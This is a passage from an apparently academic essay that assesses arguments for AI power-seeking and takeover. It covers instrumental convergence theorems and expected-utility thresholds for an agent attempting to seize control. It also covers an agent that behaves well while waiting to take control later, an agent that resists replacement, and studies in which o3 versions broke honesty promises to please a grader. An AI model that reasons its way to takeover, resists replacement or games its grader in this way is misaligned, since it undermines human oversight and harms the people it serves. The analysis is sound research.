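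Tarsney calls utilities randomly generated if they meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change the probability of a utility function. Every region in the space of possible utility functions must have positive probability. And the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

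An agent with such utilities then chooses between two positions, one of which ranks above the other on some scale. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

- The scale is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

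Each definition must hold for every way of generating utilities that meets his three conditions.

He identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about. One position has more power by inclusion if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. Suppose a town can build a park, a library or a pool. The weaker position lets the agent choose the library or the pool, and the stronger one lets it choose any of the three. If there are no ties, the park is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and it then chooses the stronger position. Otherwise it is indifferent between the positions and picks one at random. Overall, it chooses the stronger position two times out of three.

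Tarsney's proof that power by inclusion is strictly convergent generalises this reasoning. The agent never loses by choosing the stronger position, since that position still offers its favourite lottery from the weaker one. By a standard theorem of geometry, for any lottery that only the stronger position offers, some utility function ranks it above everything in the weaker position, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. Together these functions have a nonzero probability, so the agent has some chance of strictly preferring the stronger position. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks at random, so overall it chooses the stronger position with probability greater than one half. The convergence isn't absolute, because the agent may gain nothing from the extra lotteries.

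Power by interiority is more demanding. Every lottery in the weaker position must lie strictly inside the set that the stronger position offers, so that an agent in the stronger position could adjust the probabilities in any of those lotteries a little in any direction. For example, an agent with little money might be able to give one of the town's three projects a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. With more money, it could give its favourite project 90% and each of the others 5%, so it would do better whichever project it preferred.

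This kind of power is absolutely convergent. The agent has a favourite lottery among those the weaker position offers. Since the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one would improve that lottery. The stronger position offers every lottery close enough to the original, including one improved in this way. The agent therefore strictly prefers the stronger position.

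Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power means an ability the agent gets without giving anything up, it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but points out that interiority implies agents would take risks for power. If the agent values the three projects at 1, 0.5 and 0, its best lottery is worth 0.625 in the weaker position and 0.925 in the stronger one. To move to the stronger position, it would accept a risk of up to about 32% of ending up with the project it likes least.

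Tarsney also uses these results to support some of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A living agent could presumably bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power by inclusion. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1966, which shows that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. The case for resources is weaker, since few resources help with every goal.

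### Positions that power cannot rank

Real choices rarely fit these definitions, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney tries a broader definition, on which one position has more power than another if its lotteries include all of the other's after some relabelling of outcomes. This is close to Turner's idea that one room contains a copy of another, but it guarantees only weak convergence. Suppose one position gives the park, library and pool chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Another lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the park and library, the second position offers the first's lottery and one more. Yet the pool has a 1/6 chance in every lottery, so the agent's choice between the positions depends only on whether it prefers the park or the library, and the two preferences are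 equally likely.

Tarsney can restore strict convergence by requiring the relabelled lotteries to lie strictly inside the larger set. But he also proves that no scale can both rank every pair of positions and reliably predict which ones agents with random utilities will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position gives the agent a veto, which rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other gives it a boost, which makes one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the rest.

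An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It would prefer the veto, which is worth 1 to it, to the boost, which is worth 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. It would prefer the boost, which is worth 1/4 to it, to the veto, which is worth 1/9. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to prefer without knowing how common each type is, and we can't infer that from the assumption of ignorance.

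Turner's formula gives every state a number, but the number depends on how we average over reward functions, so this result still applies to the formula. The trade-school example shows in a different way that a higher number doesn't always make a position the more likely choice.

The problem largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. This position includes every possible lottery, so no agent could prefer another position to it, and most would strictly prefer it to almost any alternative. Absolute power is probably impossible, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore better predicts the behavior of an agent with a good chance of nearly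 absolute power than that of one with many strong rivals, for which seeking power would be risky and would close off other attractive options. Even the first agent might not seek power if its alternatives were already very good or the attempt required very large sacrifices.

An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If a group of friends would all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when agents would have reason to disempower others.

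### Where the results agree and differ

Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose between working and doing nothing. All three approaches favour staying on, though none of their figures is close to certainty. Two of the three final states require the machine to stay on, so by Turner's theorem at least twice as many relabellings favour staying on as favour shutdown. On Gallow's assumptions, the machine stays on two times out of three if each of the three worlds is equally likely to be its favourite. Tarsney would treat idleness and shutdown as the same outcome, since the machine does nothing to the world in either case. If the machine is never exactly indifferent between working and not working, then half the time it prefers working and needs to stay on. The other half, it is indifferent between staying on and shutdown and chooses each with equal probability, so overall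 it stays on with a probability of 75%.

Gallow and Tarsney treat Russian roulette differently. Gallow expects Sia to play because the game may offer her many more choices, and she may care about each way it could go. If only life and death count as outcomes, Tarsney's definition of power by inclusion ranks neither option above the other, because only the safe option guarantees survival and only the game allows death. They disagree less about the mathematics than about what an agent's goals concern. Tarsney's model seems more realistic for a machine that cares about results, such as whether a program passes its tests, but it doesn't cover a machine that dislikes seizing power as such. Tarsney replies that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is reasonable for an unknown agent, but developers can deliberately train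 a machine to have the aversion.

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what to expect of an agent whose goals we don't know, and Turner's count of relabellings gives equal weight to every arrangement of the same rewards. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. The theorems support part of premise 3, because they make it more likely than not that an agent with unknown goals will keep its options open when it gives up nothing by doing so. Only Tarsney's result about nearly absolute power concerns control, and it applies to agents that already have a good chance of gaining that power.

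## How much power a rational agent would seek

The theorems mostly concern whether power would be useful, but premise 3 says that agents would go on seeking it up to the point of control. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
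3. They would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would be useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad thinks this step needs an argument, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and won't abandon these for a large gain.

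Wanting some power is different from wanting all of it. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to add to it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail. Premise 3 requires agents to want that much power, though it doesn't require a catastrophe, because an agent could take control and rule kindly.

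### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose an agent can either keep its place in the present arrangement or try to seize control. Let W be the utility of full control, C that of the present arrangement and F that of a failed attempt. If p is the chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of pW + (1 − p)F. As long as W is greater than F, this is better than C when

p > (C − F) / (W − F).

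Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can set W = 1 and F = 0. The threshold is then C, the share of the possible gain that the agent already has.

Suppose an agent holds 1% of all resources and would lose everything if it tried to take control and failed. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it should try when its chance of success is above 1%. If its utility rises with the square root of its resources, it needs a chance above 10%. An agent that is easy to satisfy might already get 95% of its possible utility from the same 1%, so it would need a chance above 95%. All three would accept control if they could get it without risk or sacrifice, so showing that power is useful to an agent doesn't show how much it would risk to get it. Grace (2022) says in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that utility maximisers tend to want control of everything,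 except those that are easy to satisfy.

The threshold also depends on how bad failure would be. If developers responded to a failed attempt by retraining the agent to work against its old goals, failure might be as bad for it as control would be good (F = −1). The threshold for the agent with proportional utility would then rise from 1% to 1.01 / 2, or about 50%.

But a contented agent may have reason to act if it expects to lose what it has. Suppose the agent that is 95% satisfied thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will soon replace it, and it regards replacement as no better than a failed attempt. Then C is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the threshold falls from 95% to 9.5%. So even an agent that wants little might seek control to protect it. It would also have reason to accept a credible promise that it could keep its place.

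The relevant p is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, which may differ from its actual chance. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw some realistic chance of success, and that its estimate would be fairly accurate. An overconfident AI might try too early and fail.

Even if an agent would do better by trying to take control now than by accepting the present arrangement, it may do better still by waiting. If its chance of success is 20% now and will be 60% in ten years, it should wait unless control in ten years is worth less than about a third as much to it as control now, or someone is likely to stop it in the meantime. A weak machine could therefore behave well while planning to take control later.

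The calculation assumes an agent that looks for every way to get what it wants. Grace doubts that useful machines have to be like this. She describes a scale that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that cleverly controls the windows, to a system that would build a vast mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A machine near the middle could make an outcome much more likely without considering strange new ways to reach it, so it would never consider trying to take control. Grace also thinks customers may prefer such machines, as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

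### Impatience and deadlines

Gaining control takes time, and an agent may care less about benefits that arrive later. Suppose the agent with proportional utility would have to give up its 1% and spend ten years on the attempt. If it succeeded, it would have full control from then on, and if it failed, it would have nothing. If each year of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by δ, the agent needs a chance of success above 0.01 / δ¹⁰ for the attempt to be worthwhile.

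| Value of δ | Value of control after ten years, relative to control now | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | No chance is high enough |

Mild impatience therefore matters little to an agent that wants a lot of resources. Steep impatience makes a big difference if gaining control takes a decade, but much less if it happens quickly. If the attempt took one year, even an agent with a δ of 0.6 would need only a 1.7% chance of success.

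A deadline can remove the incentive altogether. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their play. She thinks developers may have limited commercial reasons to build machines with very long-term goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years. She also thinks it's unclear whether training on short tasks would produce long-term goals by accident. But the table suggests that a goal lasting twenty years could be enough to make an agent want control, if it expected to win control in two.

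### Agents that care about people

Thorstad refuses to rob the bank because he cares about other things, not because he is impatient or has enough money. To account for such reasons, let D be the utility an agent loses if it disempowers humanity, so that control is worth 1 − D. The agent with proportional utility now needs a chance of success above 0.01 / (1 − D), which is 2% if D is 0.5 and 10% if D is 0.9. The agent would still seek control if it were certain to succeed, unless D is at least 0.99.

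The agent that is already 95% satisfied needs far less concern for people to deter it from seeking full control. It has only 0.05 to gain, so it would never make the attempt if D were 0.05 or more. The same concern would raise the other agent's threshold only from 1% to about 1.05%. How much concern an agent needs therefore depends on how much else it wants. These figures leave out any harm to people from failed attempts, which would give both agents more reason to hold back.

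How much power an agent would seek also depends on what it values about people. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying people but not weakening their power to overrule the machine. An agent that cared only about welfare might expect to govern better than people do, and so see its control as a benefit to them. In that case, D would be zero or even negative. An agent would hold back for people's sake only if it cared whether they remained in charge.

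Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a claim about rationality. An agent can rationally refuse control if it is easy to satisfy, has a near deadline, or values people's freedom enough. The premise is much more plausible for agents that have lasting goals, always have a use for more resources, and give little weight to human control. Whether machines will be like that depends on the goals their developers give them, deliberately or not.

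### Carlsmith's argument and Thorstad's reply

The best-known case for expecting such machines comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They will make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.
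2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in very harmful ways, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this behaviour will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
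6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% by May 2022. He tries not to rely on the idea that machines maximise utility functions, so doubts about premise 1 weaken his argument only slightly. He also puts less weight than earlier writers on rapid self-improvement and on scenarios in which one agent dominates the world.

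His main reason for expecting harmful power-seeking is instrumental convergence, which he thinks applies by default to agents that plan well and understand their situation. He contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, whereas a power-seeking machine would work against anyone who tried to contain it.

Carlsmith is cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also did not deliberately steer human evolution, while people will shape many parts of the process that produces intelligent machines.

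In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) names three conditions for concern: the machine can plan strategically, its motives extend over long periods, and its incentives make seeking power the most rational choice. He expects the first two to arise by default. The third depends on factors such as how easy a takeover would be and how well people can control the machines. These correspond roughly to p, C and F in the calculation above.

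Thorstad replies that a machine's goals must be badly wrong before it would disempower humanity. A system that valued people's drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned (its goals would differ from what people want) but not dangerous. He names two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

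An agent might, for example, count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 100 and each new factory as a gain of 1. It wouldn't disempower humanity for 50 factories, but it would for 10,000. Thorstad has scruples about robbing a bank, but he has presumably never stood to gain that much from it. A superintelligent agent might stand to gain that much from disempowering humanity, because it could do far more with the world's resources. But an agent with limited desires would not make this trade for any number of factories if its concern for people outweighed everything it could gain from control.

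Thorstad considers two ways training could produce badly wrong goals. One is that developers reward the wrong thing. An agent whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that aims to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. The other is that a goal that worked in training leads to different behaviour in a new setting. An agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

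Thorstad doubts that such failures will become catastrophic in capable systems. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. He also expects that training systems in a wider range of environments will make them less likely to learn the wrong goal.

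Grace makes a similar case, pointing out that programs that generate pictures of faces rarely leave out the nose. She thinks that if machines learned human values as well as they have learned faces, their goals might fall within the range of values people already hold. She adds that selfish people usually behave well because crime isn't in their interest, though she expects this incentive to work less well on more capable machines. In the calculation, an agent as strong as a whole state would have a better p than a burglar. Grace makes an important exception for machines that understand their situation, which might only pretend to have the goals their trainers wanted. Their real goals could then be almost anything.

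This exception also limits what Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o can show, because the model had to describe a good choice, which a machine can do without being disposed to make one.

### The goals that training produces

Gallow's model draws an agent's desires at random, but developers don't choose goals that way. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task, a grader (usually an automated process) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The AI could get high scores by trying to do what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. These two approaches look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

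Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards some feature f and developers who want its opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed the two. The researchers then measured how often each copy's work showed the feature:

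gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the developers want it.

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to mention both parties because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that its users like the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

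They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
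|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The choice was often explicit in the late version's reasoning, so the late version wasn't breaking its promise out of confusion. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also chose the grader's preference more often on neutral matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and EU law.

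The two versions are harder to compare because both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The results also cover only programming tasks and unfinished models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So this kind of training can make a model give more weight to its grader, but it doesn't always do so.

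Even so, the study weakens Thorstad's hope that broader training will correct bad goals. A model that has learned to pursue keys instead of chests gets a low score once pursuing keys no longer gets it chests. But a model that accurately predicts what its grader will reward can score well in every environment, so training has nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues add that safety training might only teach such a model which behaviour earns rewards in which settings.

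More varied training might even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* explains why with a simple mathematical model, in which an AI can approach each task either by thinking about the reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and the AI improves at each approach in proportion to how often it uses it. On a single task, thinking about the reward wins if it works better at the start or improves faster. With many tasks, it has another advantage, because practicing it on one task also helps with others. The habit of asking what the grader will check could help with both sorting lists and designing a web page, while a trick for sorting lists may be little help with the web page.

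In this model, even an AI that rarely thinks about rewards at first will end up doing so habitually if its training is varied enough. This assumes that thinking about the reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an AI that is thinking about the reward, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that ordinary reasoning skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so a habit isn't dangerous just because it is useful in many settings.

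Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formally describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training and tests that description on language models. It aims to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested what they pursued in over 250 new environments. The features that stood out in training largely determined how the agents behaved, which suggests that training produces goals that are neither random nor reliably the intended ones.

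None of this shows that reward-seekers would want control. A model that cares only about its score on the present task would have little use for lasting power. A model that wanted high scores for as long as possible might have reason to take over the grading process and keep people from taking it back. Another might please its graders only to avoid being modified before it had more influence. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these models, because all of them do what they think the grader rewards as long as that reward matters to them.

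*Physics of RL* notes that the same analysis could apply to seeking power as a means, which would spread if it raised scores on enough of the training tasks. A model gets little practice at seeking power when it fixes a bug in an hour, but it could get a great deal from running a simulated company for ten years, because building up money and influence early would give it more to work with later.

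## Whether better decision-makers win out over time: results from markets

According to premise 4, agents that make better decisions do increasingly well relative to agents that make worse ones, whatever their goals. Economists have studied a version of this idea since 1950, partly to defend their models, which assume that firms and investors choose far more rationally than real ones do. Their version, called the market selection hypothesis, is that market competition transfers wealth over time to traders with more accurate beliefs.

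In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could predict which firms survive without assuming that anybody chooses well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for shrewd planners. Similarly, firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts how Milton Friedman used the same reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits.

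Alchian himself made the more modest claim that a firm has to do better only than its actual competitors, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Premise 4 therefore doesn't depend on premise 1. Machines with gaps or cycles in their preferences could still displace people if the machines made fewer serious mistakes than people do.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way.

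### How much to stake

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money, as often as it likes, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth on heads in every round, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The logarithm of its wealth then grows on average by

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest when f is 0.2, where it equals about 0.020, or roughly 2% growth a round. Staking this fraction is called the Kelly rule, after a paper of 1956. For even-money bets the fraction is simply the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Lv and Meister (2009), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes*, cite a theorem by Leo Breiman that someone who follows the rule will, with probability 1, do better in the long run than someone who follows any other strategy.

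Here is what happens to a gambler who starts with $1 and plays 100 rounds:

| Fraction staked | Average wealth over all possible outcomes | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | Nothing |

Larger stakes always raise the average, but beyond 20% they make the typical result worse. A gambler who stakes everything every round has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds and ending up with $1,024. The average wealth after ten rounds is therefore $6.19, compared with $1.48 under the Kelly rule.

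Both gamblers can have coherent preferences, meaning preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. An agent whose utility is proportional to its wealth should stake everything each time, and one whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth should stake 20%. Neither makes a mistake by its own standards, but the one that stakes everything is almost certain to be ruined, so having coherent preferences doesn't ensure survival.

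Long-run dominance depends on an agent's share of total wealth, which can't exceed 100%. If the two gamblers owned everything between them, the reckless one's expected share after ten rounds would be only about 0.6%. Its expected wealth after 100 rounds is much higher than the other gambler's, but that average of $83 million comes entirely from a chance of about one in 15 sextillion that it wins every round.

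If there are many reckless gamblers, they can own most of the wealth as a group for a while, even though nearly all of them lose everything. Out of a million reckless gamblers betting on separate coins, about 6,000 would survive ten rounds, and they would hold about $6.2 million between them. A million followers of the Kelly rule would hold about $1.5 million. By the 27th round, we would expect only one reckless gambler to be left.

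Firms face a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise their expected dividends. These firms cap their reserves, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Investors with mistaken beliefs can also earn higher expected returns than those with accurate beliefs, because they take on more risk, but we can't infer from their expected returns who will survive.

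### Accuracy and patience

Market prices set the odds, and they change with what traders believe and how much money each of them has. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) starts with a simple case in which one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. A trader with logarithmic utility divides its savings between the tickets in proportion to its beliefs. If it thinks heads has a 60% chance, it spends 60% on heads and 40% on tails. When both tickets cost 50 cents, heads multiplies its money by 1.2 and tails by 0.8, the same results as the Kelly rule gives.

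Now let the coin be fair, and let one trader know this while another believes that heads has a 60% chance. Both pay the same prices, so only their beliefs affect how their fortunes compare. After one head and one tail, the mistaken trader's wealth, relative to the accurate trader's, has changed by a factor of

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96.

The trader with less accurate beliefs falls behind by about 2% a toss. If both traders save equally, its share of the wealth shrinks towards zero and the price of a heads ticket approaches the accurate value of 50 cents, even if neither trader learns anything.

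Saving matters as well. A trader's discount factor β is the value it puts on a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, and a trader with logarithmic utility saves that fraction of its wealth. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index. If q(s) is the true probability of outcome s and b(s) is the trader's belief, the index is

ln β − Σ q(s) ln(q(s) / b(s)).

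The sum, called relative entropy, measures how far the trader's beliefs diverge from the truth, and is zero if they are correct. Any trader with a lower index than another trader eventually vanishes, meaning its consumption falls towards zero.

A patient trader can therefore afford to be wrong:

| | Patient but mistaken | Accurate but impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Believed chance of heads | 0.6 | 0.5 |
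| ln β | −0.0202 | −0.0513 |
| Divergence from the truth | 0.0204 | 0 |
| Survival index | −0.0406 | −0.0513 |

The mistaken trader loses about 2% a toss through its bets but gains about 3% by saving more. If the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader will typically be more than 40,000 times as rich as the accurate one after 1,000 tosses. The ratio of the price of heads to the price of tails then settles near 60 to 40, and nobody with much money is left to bet against it. The result depends on these numbers, though. The accurate trader would win if its discount factor were 0.97, or if the mistaken trader thought heads had a 65% chance.

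Expected utility theory doesn't require patience, so the accurate trader isn't irrational to consume early, as it prefers. Premise 4 is therefore false if "deciding better" means choosing well by one's own preferences on the basis of true beliefs, because an agent can do this and still end up with almost nothing.

### What the theorem assumes

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) proves that only beliefs and discount factors determine survival in a broad class of economies. This is surprising after the example of the two gamblers, whose fates depended on their attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley had also found that attitudes to risk mattered in a 1992 model. If everyone saved at the same rate, a trader with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility would drive out all the others, including rational traders with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk.

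Traders' attitudes to risk stop affecting whether they survive when they can also choose how much to save and can bet on the whole future course of events. Two traders with fixed but different beliefs about a coin expect it to land heads with different long-run frequencies, and each thinks the frequency the other expects is practically impossible. So each sells everything it would own in the futures it has ruled out, in return for more in the futures it expects. If one of them is right, it ends up owning what there is to consume in the future that actually happens.

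This reasoning needs several assumptions:

- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every event that affects them.
- The total to be consumed stays between fixed limits.
- All traders dislike risk, and their last scraps of consumption are worth so much to them that they never risk losing everything. This excludes the gambler who stakes it all.
- Nobody assigns zero probability to something that can happen.
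- Traders accept market prices as given and don't try to influence them.

Even under these assumptions, a trader that ties for the highest index may not survive. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley show that with more than three possible outcomes in each period, a trader can vanish if its beliefs lie between those of others with the same index. This can happen even to a trader with correct beliefs, when the others are wrong but patient enough to match its index. Each of the others does extremely well in some runs of luck, and one of them is always far ahead of the trader in between.

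### Learning against competitors

The traders in these examples never change their minds. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study traders that learn, and they measure performance by regret. A trader's regret after T rounds is how far the logarithm of its wealth has fallen short of what the best fixed division of its money would have achieved, chosen with hindsight. For any two traders n and m,

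ln(wealth of n / wealth of m) = regret of m − regret of n + a constant,

where the constant depends only on their initial wealth. It follows that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

Bayesian traders start with a list of hypotheses and update the probability of each, while "no-regret" learners adjust to results without assuming much about how the market works. If a Bayesian's finite list includes the truth, its expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero, but its total regret can still grow in proportion to ln T, where T is the number of rounds. The learner then loses nearly all its wealth to the Bayesian. This happens gradually, because a regret gap of ln T reduces its relative wealth in proportion to 1/T. A gap that grew by the same amount every round would reduce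 it exponentially.

But the Bayesian's advantage is fragile. In one simulation, one of two outcomes had a 70% chance. The closest hypothesis on the Bayesian's list put it at 80%, while the other trader's list included the correct 70%. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half of the wealth about half of the time. In the last 500,000 of a million rounds, the other trader held almost all of the wealth almost all of the time. Small errors in updating can be just as damaging, and a Bayesian that has become almost certain of one hypothesis may adapt very slowly if the world changes.

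Bales expects AI systems to move towards expected utility maximisation without getting very close to it. In a market of this kind, a system that is closer to it than people are would beat them, but would lose to a competitor that is closer still. A powerful machine with a slightly wrong theory of the world could lose in the long run to a less powerful method that learns from its results.

### Bets that nobody can make

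Traders lose money through false beliefs only if others can bet against those beliefs. Suppose a market lets people bet on whether it will rain but not on how heavily. A trader that is wrong about how often rain is heavy can stay wrong forever without losing money, because nobody can bet against it on that question. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that when markets are incomplete, a range of beliefs is always compatible with a trader's survival, and some of them are false. They also construct economies in which a trader that is both mistaken and more impatient than its accurate rival survives and continues to affect prices.

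When markets are incomplete, traders with mistaken beliefs can even end up richer than traders with accurate ones. In an example by Blume and Easley, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders see that saving is a poor bargain at that price, so they consume more now instead. They are right to do so, but the optimists save too much and eventually own nearly everything.

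Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy a contract that pays out if a certain technology causes a disaster in 200 years, so a machine that foresaw the disaster couldn't easily profit by betting against people who didn't. We should expect better judgement to pay most where results come quickly and people can bet on them, as in share trading.

### Growth, crowds and finite lives

Attitudes to risk matter again in an economy that keeps growing. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that, other things being equal, the trader that is effectively less averse to risk survives. In the usual model, one number, γ, measures both how much a trader dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year with no uncertainty, and two equally patient traders have a γ of 1 and a γ of 3. The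 second trader prefers to consume more of its future wealth early, so it saves less. Once the first trader owns nearly everything, the second's consumption grows by only about 0.67% a year, so its share of total consumption shrinks towards zero even though it consumes more every year.

The traders in Muraviev's model also learn from a public signal about growth. A trader that wrongly dismisses the signal as noise can outlast one that trusts it far too much.

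When there are enough traders, lucky ones can end up richer than skilled ones. In *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) considers a crowd of unskilled traders who each hold a different fixed belief about a coin, so that between them they cover every possibility. They compete with skilled traders who start with an open mind and update correctly. When γ is below 1, the unskilled group always ends up with all the wealth. Most of its members think that prices are wrong and expect to profit from this, so they save more, and some of them happen to hold beliefs that fit the results. When γ is above 1, the prospect of profit makes them save less, and the skilled group wins. Prices become accurate in either case, so the result supports the hypothesis about prices but not about who gets rich.

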